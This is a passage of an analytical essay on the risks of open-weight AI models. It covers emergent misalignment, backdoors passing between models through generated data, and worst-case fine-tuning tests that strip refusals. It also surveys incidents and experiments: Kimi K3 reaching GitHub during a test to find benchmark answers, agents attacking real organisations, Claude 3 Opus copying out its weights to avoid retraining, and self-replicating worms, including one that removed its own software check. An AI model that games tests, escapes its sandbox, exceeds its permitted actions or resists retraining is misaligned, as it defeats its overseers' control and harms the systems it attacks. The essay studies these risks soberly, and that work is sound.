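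Other training data can have the same effect, and some of it looks harmless. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice and on expressions of eccentric tastes. In one training example, reproduced in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the assistant admits to "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used chemistry answers that people had written on a public question-and-answer site. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. Training on the most upvoted answers, which a careful modifier might well have chosen, also caused it, to a lesser degree.

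Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 data sets known to cause the effect, which gave them 104 derivatives, and tested these for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will of course give more of it. For each behaviour they calculated

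shift = (*r*_after − *r*_before) / (1 − *r*_before)

where *r* is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size did not predict the shift, which was 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.236 for Qwen3-8B and 0.197 for Qwen3-32B. Domingues and colleagues also trained on control data that paired the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no shift. Well-intentioned fine-tuning therefore often does no harm of this kind, although the upvoted chemistry answers show that good data can still cause it.

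The extreme scores are hard to interpret. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the adapters left part of it unchanged in 48 of its 64 layers, so another training method might have changed the model more. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once and used other AI models to judge the answers.

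Even so, models differ so much that a result for one is little guide to another. But a developer could run the same 13 fine-tunes on its own model before release to find out how susceptible it is. That would show whether modifiers in general should expect trouble, though it wouldn't predict what any one modifier will get.

People who modify a model can also test the result, but a short test may miss the problem. Many researchers use the eight questions from the original experiment. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, although the models shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. The same paper cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which attempts to prevent emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context came up.

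### Traits that pass through unrelated data

With bad medical advice, a modifier who reads the training data can at least see that something is wrong with it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, removes that protection. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers give a "teacher" model standing instructions that it loves cats.
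2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instructions about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before, although its training data contained no mention of cats. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

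*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and backdoors can pass from a teacher model to a student in the same way as a harmless taste for cats. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with extra training in counting letters. It wrote answers to ordinary instructions, and a second copy trained on those answers became better at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the extra training, stayed at the original 26.6% accuracy.

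This matters for open-weight models because so many of them are derived from a few base models. Someone who fine-tunes one Qwen derivative on text generated by another meets the condition of a shared base model, perhaps without knowing it. They will not be able to tell from reading the text what else the student model may acquire.

A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs without sharing its base, but a shared base makes the effect much stronger. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The student with the same base named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

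*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examines what a "shared base" consists of, using small models whose training history is public. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, the student showed a stronger preference than every control in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, the student did so in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

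Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, the adapter method, because it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out, not far above the original 8.9%. Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights. An effect limited to adapters would still matter, because people with modest hardware use them. The sensitivity to instructions is more reassuring, because it suggests that many accidental transfers will be too weak to notice, but a tester who uses the wrong instructions could also miss a strong one.

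### Forecasting side effects from the data

If these side effects follow rules, someone who knows the rules and the training data may be able to predict them. Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that its pattern can be seen before fine-tuning. They ran the unaltered model on the training prompts and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They then measured how far the activations for each test prompt were from that average. After fine-tuning, the model gave more malicious answers to prompts close to the average than to distant ones.

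Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order of the prompts perfectly. When Li and colleagues changed only the format of the data, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

The correlation is impressive, but a modifier could use it only to identify which prompts are most at risk, not to estimate how often the model will misbehave. Li and colleagues also report the layer of the model where the correlation was strongest, but a forecaster would have to choose a layer in advance. Zhang and colleagues got a weaker result with a related method. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers were. They also needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions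 to fit their statistical model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for subliminal learning and a way to predict which traits will transfer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues found that telling the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's output. Different models represent concepts differently, so a vector learned from one model's output does little in another. To predict whether a trait will transfer, they add its vector to the unaltered model and measure how much the model's answers change. Across 16 animals, this change correlated at 0.752 with what the student later learned. The vectors for four animals had no effect,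 and none of those four traits transferred.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast how often a model would show a trait after fine-tuning. They averaged the activations that a training set produces in the unaltered model, added the average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and counted how often the suspected trait appeared. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B and four innocent-looking datasets, each made to instil a preference.

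| Preference | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Two forecasts are good. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but would have left someone modifying the model quite unprepared for the result, and the one for New York City is wrong. Wang and colleagues also chose the strength of the added signal by trying a range and taking the best result, and it isn't clear how a user could do that without already knowing the outcome. A forecaster also has to know which trait to check for, and few people would think to check a file of numbers for one involving Ronald Reagan.

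All these methods need the data used to modify the model. They may one day help a careful modifier, or a website that receives the data along with the model, catch a problem early. But a developer can't use them before release, because it doesn't know what data thousands of strangers will train the model on. Casper and colleagues write that even for a model's original training, a practical theory that predicts which abilities will emerge "remains elusive".

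### What later software adds to old weights

A released model can also become more useful, and more dangerous, without any change to its weights. People write better prompts, connect it to a web browser, or run it inside better agent software (a harness or scaffold). Developers test a model with the software available at the time, but users go on to run it with newer software. The worm that a Toronto team built around a 2025 model is one example of such later use.

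Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published methods of improving models after training, including fine-tuning. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computing power that would have produced it. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Based on these figures, a developer who judged a model safe in 2023 should have expected other people to make it perform like a model trained with several times the computing power.

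Those multiples describe the models and benchmarks of 2023 and may not hold for current models, which developers already train extensively to use tools. More recent evidence covers only single tasks. *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, by Iozzo, compares open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software bugs. The open models did worse on harder targets, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout, although it has the same base model as GLM-5, and Iozzo concludes that post-training matters more than architecture. This is one person's experiment on one skill, and it doesn't give a multiple of training resources that could be compared with Davidson and colleagues' figures, but it does show that the gains have continued.

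### Testing for the worst case

A developer can argue that it doesn't need to foresee each modification, because it can make the most harmful ones itself before release and test how dangerous the resulting model is. If the worst version is tolerable, less harmful ones should be too.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and rewards make the ones its trainers want more likely. First it rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

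The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist question sets and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string. The model had a command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained the solutions.

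Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Much of the improvement came from the browser and the absence of refusals. The model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

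In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. None of the models, including o3, got through a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

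A bound on ability also helps predict what accidental modifications could do. A derivative that turns malicious through careless fine-tuning can't do more than the underlying model is capable of, so if the strongest deliberate modification can't break into a network, an accidental one probably can't either. But much harm takes little ability, and a model doesn't have to be good at biology to tell a distressed user to take an overdose. Tests like OpenAI's don't cover that kind of harm.

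### How the bound expires

A worst-case test shows that a model can do at least what the testers got it to do. Treating the result as an upper limit assumes that nobody else will get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues had unusually good grounds for that assumption because they had OpenAI's own training methods, and they were open about where it might fail.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, assumes a modifier who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That covers nearly everyone who modifies models. A government might spend more, although one that can train its own models has less use for gpt-oss.

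The assumption about data is weaker. Wallace and colleagues call their training sets relatively small, and the sets contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did not try training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their agent software was simple, and they cite earlier work in which more elaborate software improved results. Iozzo's findings suggest the same.

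All of these assumptions weaken over time as processors get cheaper, agent software improves, and stronger models become available to write training data. The post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 more than tripled the number of exploit-writing tasks the model solved. Z.ai did that work itself, but GLM-5.2's weights were public, so another well-funded team could have tried something similar. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 that missed this improvement would have set the upper bound too low.

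The comparison with other models also changes, but in the developer's favour. By the autumn of 2026 an attacker would have little reason to start with gpt-oss when GLM-5.3 is free to download. The additional risk from gpt-oss has therefore probably fallen since its release, even though someone could probably do more with it now than they could then. The claim that a model is "no more dangerous than what already exists" can remain true while all the available models become more dangerous.

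Petropoulos and colleagues make this objection to OpenAI's test, which they say relied on "a moving target" and the company's internal framework, without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points above the best one available, the tenth model will score 30 points above the starting level, yet each developer can truthfully say it added little. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of such a series, and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

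The comparison errs on the side of caution in one respect. The researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm and tested the other open-weight models as released, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. This also means the test did not establish the worst case for the other models. A developer can repeat such a test with newer methods after release, but it can no longer withdraw the model if the result changes.

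### Many derivatives of a few models

The number of modified models with serious faults may be predictable even when nobody can predict which models will have them. People who disagree about whether modifications are predictable can therefore both be right, because those who say they aren't often mean individual cases, while those who say the risk is predictable often mean totals. Suppose that people make 10,000 derivatives of open-weight models, and that each has a 0.1% chance of a serious fault, independently of the rest. (The 0.1% is invented; nobody has measured such a rate.) The expected number of faulty models is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that there are none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%, and there will almost certainly be between 4 and 17. An insurer or a regulator could plan for about ten without knowing which models they would be.

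The calculation assumes that faults occur independently, but faults in derivatives of the same model do not. Suppose instead that the 10,000 models descend from ten originals, with 1,000 derivatives each. Each original has a 0.1% chance of the fault, and all its derivatives inherit it. The expected number of faulty models is still ten (10 × 0.001 × 1,000). But the chance of none is now 0.999^10, or about 99%, and in the remaining 1% of cases at least 1,000 models are faulty, so a plan for about ten faulty models would be wrong in every case.

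Some faults probably come from a modifier's own data and affect one derivative, while others are shared by models derived from the same original. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the same 13 data sets changed Ministral-3-14B drastically and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all, so people who make the same mistake with the same original are likely to get similar results. Results are also likely to be similar when many modifiers use the same popular training data. Casper and colleagues add that long chains of modification give any one participant more opportunity to introduce harmful behaviour, including backdoors, which may then pass to everyone further down the chain.

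Through subliminal learning, a fault can spread between models even when neither descends from the other, and it spreads most easily when they share a base model. For example, if one derivative acquires a fault and its owner publishes text it generated, other people may train derivatives of the same base on that text, and those models can acquire the fault too.

Shared ancestry also makes some faults easier to deal with. Testers who find an inherited fault in the original have found it in all 1,000 derivatives, and they can use a record of which models descend from it to work out whom to warn. A fault that spread from one model to another through generated text is harder to trace, because a record of weights would show that both models came from the same original but not that one had trained the other.

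## Whether a released model can spread or change without a person modifying it

In every case so far, a released model changed only after someone downloaded the weights and did something with them. A file of weights can't act by itself, but a model running as an agent can, and it could send a copy of its weights to another machine. To support much of a conclusion about containment, the argument about release would need a fifth premise about whether the model can get past its operator's controls.

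### Four events that people call escape

The most common of these events is an agent leaving its test environment. Testers usually run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off set of machines, and the agent leaves it by reaching a network, file or computer that they meant to keep off limits. The weights normally stay on their original server, and only the agent's requests get out.

Copying itself to another machine is more demanding. A working copy needs the weights, the inference code, the agent software and the agent's instructions, all installed on hardware that can run them. ("Itself" is a loose word here, since an agent can install a different model's weights just as well.)

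The copy then has to keep running, but a restart may end it, or the server's owner may notice the heavy use and shut it down. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, covers this ability and three others: obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights and installing them on new hardware. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the component tasks.

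An agent may also change its own weights, or the instructions and software it runs with. Rewriting instructions can be as simple as editing a text file, but changing weights takes a training run.

### Kimi K3's test incident

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The next month Frontier Security, an American start-up, reported that the model had reached the public internet while the start-up was testing how well it could defend computer systems. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the model examined its surroundings, found that it could connect to GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's own files and searched them for the answers. Business Standard adds that the model did not attack any outside website or service.

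The people who set up the environment had let some outgoing traffic through, including connections to GitHub, which Frontier said it had not meant to allow. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but also blamed the model for taking advantage of it.

Frontier built the sandbox with Inspect, a free software framework for testing models that AISI publishes. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, misleadingly described the sandbox as the British government's. AISI told WIRED that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible", that users are responsible for configuring Inspect, and that it had published detailed guidance on doing so. Frontier and AISI disagree about who was at fault for the open connection, but neither claims that the model broke through a working barrier.

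Singer also called Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model" because it lacks the guardrails of its American rivals. The incident is weak evidence for that, since the model did no hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. Other models take shortcuts too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

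Closed models did worse things that summer. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and broke into real companies' systems, so such incidents can happen without open weights. In some cases, the testers had deliberately lowered the model's safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in July in which agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and had disabled some safety filters. Many people would also call this incident an escape, but the agents had no closed network to get out of. They crossed a limit on what they were supposed to do with their access.

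### Copying to another machine

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities of AI systems, published the most direct test of self-replication, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server and set up a working copy of its model and agent software there. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests. Pan and colleagues had earlier reached a 70% success rate with an open-weight Qwen model, but their agent already had access to the second machine.

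Air and colleagues tested four open-weight Qwen models, which tried to copy their own weights. They also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which tried to copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because they had no access to their own.

| Model | Attempts | Refused | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
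| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (copying Qwen) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (copying Qwen) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

If refusals count as failures, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's success rate drops sharply, to 7% of attempts. The higher figure, which excludes refusals, is probably more relevant for open-weight models, since anyone planning an attack can first modify the model so that it doesn't refuse.

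Breaking in was often easier than copying the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the server in 30 of the 47 attempts it didn't refuse, but got a copy running in only nine. Many runs failed when the first agent handed over to a second, which had to find and transfer the model's files. Air and colleagues had not optimised the software for any of the open-weight models, and expect that doing so would raise the success rates. Newer models also do better at the same size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never completed a copy, while its successor did so in 13% of attempts.

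The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the first copy succeeded in 9% of attempts and the second in 6%. The first step had a 19% success rate, so if each step were tried only once and the attempts were independent, all three would succeed in about one chain in a thousand (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new round from a saved copy of the last successful machine, so the copies did not have to keep the chain going themselves.

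In a separate demonstration, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. Agents running on successive copies then spread the model to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without further human help. One completed chain shows that this can happen, but is not enough to estimate a success rate. The researchers had rented all four machines, planted a weakness in each of the three targets, and arranged for every copy to find its next target under the same name.

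### The Toronto worm

A worm is malware that spreads across a network by copying itself from machine to machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), by a team led from the University of Toronto, describes a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out how to attack each machine it reaches. The team used an unaltered model from 2025 that fits on a single processor. The worm installed the model on the machines it took over that had a suitable processor. On weaker machines it installed only the agent software, which sent queries to a copy of the model elsewhere.

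The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simulated household and office devices. They did this 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The average run reached 5.1 generations of copies, and the longest reached seven. (Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their percentage matches the share of the 31.3 weaknesses it had correctly identified.)

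According to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*, only 44% of the worm's individual attacks worked, and most failures came from faulty code rather than a wrong idea about how to attack. The worm spread as far as it did because many copies could keep trying.

It also read security advisories during the run and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. A worst-case test of that model in 2025 could not have included those flaws.

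The model's contribution is hard to separate from the researchers'. They built software that divided an attack into stages, kept notes on what the agent had learned, and supplied guidance suited to the machine under attack. They say a small model left to issue commands freely fails quickly. Anyone repeating the result would need to build similar software, and Guan and colleagues have withheld the worm's code and many details of its design. That is a sensible precaution, but other researchers can't yet check the result independently, except through a vetting process the university is setting up. The paper was still under peer review when the team published it.

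### Hardware, targets and defenders

Both experiments used networks that were easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine that the Toronto worm attacked had at least one planted weakness, and none ran active defence software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this density of weaknesses is artificial and that they did not test whether the worm could find scattered targets or avoid detection. Palisade's servers each had one simple weakness, lacked the usual protective layers, and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them.

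Finding targets may be the greatest obstacle. Air and colleagues gave the agent a target's name, but an agent on the open internet would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable processor. They think this is the likely bottleneck because few internet-facing servers have such processors. Guan and colleagues point out that the kinds of processor they used have sold in the millions. Both may be right, since many of those processors are in data centres or on internal networks that outsiders can't reach directly. The Toronto design also needs fewer of them, because one machine with a good processor can serve many machines that lack one.

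A worm's growth depends on how many new copies each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a copy gets to make *n* attempts, it will produce *np* new copies on average. The number of copies can keep growing only while *np* is greater than 1. At Palisade's 6% success rate for the third machine, *n* has to be at least 17. At the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on the first machine, four attempts are enough. A successful copy took between 30 and 60 minutes to make, so 17 attempts would probably fit into a day, but it would be harder to find 17 suitable machines for every copy.

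The speed of copying also matters, because the owners of the machines may notice. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and argue that copies could multiply much faster than people find them. They list signs that might reveal an agent, such as large file transfers and unusual processor use, but these are also routine in companies that work with AI. The 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and an intruder that keeps a $25,000 processor busy is presumably easier to notice than one that only reads e-mail.

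Researchers have largely not tested how long copies would last against people trying to remove them. Palisade's researchers stopped the chain after three copies, while the last one was still running. The Toronto worm kept going for a week without human help, but nobody was cleaning the infected machines. Guan and colleagues argue that disabling some copies would not stop the rest, which could reinfect the cleaned machines. This follows from the worm's design, but reinfection would be much harder if defenders also repaired the weaknesses. The team left out features that would have helped the worm hide or resist removal, so a criminal's version might last longer.

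### Who sets the goal

In both experiments, people told the agent to spread. Air and colleagues measured whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability), but not whether it tries (propensity). On propensity, they cite AISI, which reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although measured capability had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

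Air and colleagues cite two studies in which other researchers provoked such attempts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a group of servers, put them under operational pressure, and found that more than half of the models tried to replicate. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. These results show that models can behave this way in circumstances that researchers arranged, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

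Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known attacks than about systems spreading on their own initiative. The evidence seems to support that view. An open-weight model can spread without anyone modifying it, as the Toronto model did, but nobody has yet shown one doing so without people who launched it and told it to. The absence of spontaneous attempts is only partly reassuring, because a criminal can supply the goal in one sentence. Still, it means that somebody starts the process and that investigators would have a person to look for.

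### What open weights add

Open weights make self-replication easier because the agent doesn't have to steal them. An agent running on a closed model would first have to get the weights off the developer's servers. An agent running on an open-weight model may already have the weights on the same machine, and if it doesn't, it can download a copy. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without the researchers suggesting it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often, so even an agent that runs on a closed model can spread an open one.

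Open weights also remove the central off switch that the provider of a hosted model has. Guan and colleagues' worm doesn't depend on a provider, so it can't be stopped by refusing service or limiting usage. The owner of each infected machine can still disconnect it, but nobody can disconnect all the copies at once. This matters once copies are running on machines whose owners don't know about them. It changes little for an operator who runs one local copy in a well-guarded sandbox, because that operator can shut it off.

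Frontier argued, according to The Next Web, that anybody can already run the Chinese model Kimi K3, while the American models were unreleased or had lowered safeguards. Frontier is right about availability, but Kimi K3's size makes it a poor candidate for copying itself. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, nearly 12 times the 119 gigabytes that Palisade's agents had to transfer for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Small models can spread most easily, and although they are usually less capable, they are improving. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

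Defenders also use open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models but ran into the models' guardrails. According to Axios, they used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

### Changing code, instructions and weights

The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code, although the researchers had neither told it to improve itself nor designed it to depend on doing so. iTnews reports that when copies crashed on certain machines because of a faulty check in their software, the worm that had made them removed the check and tried again. Guan and colleagues conclude that no protection located on a machine the agent controls can count as a security boundary. They had put their own containment in the layer that runs the virtual machines, where the agent couldn't reach it. Operators can do the same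 to confine an agent, whether the model is open or closed.

Instructions can also spread between agents while the weights stay where they are. iTnews reports that researchers at Chinese and Singaporean universities built ClawWorm in March 2026 to attack OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework. A single message changed an agent's stored settings so that the malicious instructions survived a restart, and the agent then passed them on to other agents. The attack succeeded 64.5% of the time in a controlled test across four underlying models. Each agent kept using the model it already had, so a search for copied weights would not detect the spread.

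Neither worm changed any weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) came closer to a model that changes its own weights in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. Their model wrote training data from a text it was given, and their software fine-tuned the model on that data. They rewarded the model for writing data that led to better answers after training. Its accuracy on questions about the texts, which it couldn't see while answering, rose from 32.7% before any fine-tuning to 47.0%. But its performance on earlier material declined as the updates accumulated. The researchers also supplied the texts, the training software and the test used to decide which changes to keep.

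### Whether released models evolve

People often say that open-weight models "evolve" after release. In biology, evolution by natural selection requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and selection (some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves). Because the word "evolve" suggests a process that nobody directs, it matters whether released models meet these conditions and who does the selecting.

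Published derivatives of open-weight models meet the conditions for evolution by selection. Fine-tuning produces variation, a derivative inherits most of what its parent's weights contain, and models that people like get more descendants than models that nobody downloads. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, applied the comparison with evolution to nearly two million models on Hugging Face. They took each model's traits, such as its licence and languages, from the description published with it. Models from the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did.

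They found that two models made from the same parent tended to be more alike than parent and child. In the simplest biological picture, each derivative would pick up small random changes of its own and the reverse would be true, since two siblings would be separated by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Siblings are probably more alike because people who modify the same model often want the same things from it. Licences also tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent's licence, so derivatives do not reliably inherit the original developer's limits on use.

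The way released models change resembles the breeding of plants or dogs more than natural selection. Some people choose which changes to make, and others choose which modified models to use and build on. The direction of change depends on what these people want, such as smaller models or models without refusals. Calling this process evolution is reasonable as long as it doesn't imply that the models are changing themselves.

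Released systems that meet the conditions without people are harder to find. The copies in Palisade's experiment varied in how the agents had set them up, but they all had the same weights, and nothing suggests that the differences made some copies better at spreading. The Toronto worm made edits to its code, which would amount to evolution if later copies kept them and spread further as a result. The experiment averaged about five generations in a week, which left little opportunity for that to happen.

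Agents have met all three conditions in the laboratory. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let coding agents rewrite their own software. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive of working versions to build on. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents inherited changes to their code, and no person chose between the agents, but the underlying language model stayed fixed. The researchers also chose the test, paid for the computing power and confined the agents to a sandbox. They selected for programming skill, whereas a worm on other people's machines would be selected for making more copies and avoiding removal, whatever its creator had wanted.

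If something like that happened outside a laboratory, the agent software and instructions would probably change before the weights did, because they are small, an agent can edit them in seconds, and a mistake ruins only one copy. Changing the weights would require training on stolen hardware and a way to tell whether the result had improved. So for now, a model that spread like the Toronto worm would probably have exactly the weights its developer published. Anyone who found a copy could identify the model by comparing the files, but no model hub would list where the other copies were.

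## What public records show about modified models

Copies made by a worm appear on no public list, but people who deliberately modify models often leave a public record by publishing the results. Premise 4 is that nobody can track who altered which copy. In their July 2026 letter, Microsoft and other companies that defend open weights partly agreed, conceding that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The difficulty depends first on what people declare when they upload a modified model.

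### What a model page declares

On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder of files with its own web page. The main text on the page is the model card, where the uploader can describe what the model is for, how they made it and what risks they know of. The card's file opens with a short block of labelled fields that software can read. The base-model field names the model's parent. *ModelTables* (2025) treats an entry in this field as declaring that the model was derived from its parent through fine-tuning, an adapter, quantization or merging.

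Another field names the licence, which may be permissive, like Apache 2.0 or MIT, or may restrict how and where people use the model. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Meta's Llama licence restricts both. The page also shows the number of downloads, which the hub counts itself. The uploader supplies the parent and the licence and can leave either blank.

Many uploaders write little or nothing about their models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found that 67% of models had a card, with a median length of 238 words. Even a short card can help identify a model's parent when the base-model field is missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases, nearly all of them fine-tuned models, from a data set whose compilers had removed the fields and kept the text. A simple program listed the models that each card mentioned,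 in order of appearance. The true parent was on the list in 54.3% of cases, and when it was, it almost always came first. The rate may be lower when uploaders left the field blank themselves, since they probably wrote less about the parent too.

### Building a lineage graph

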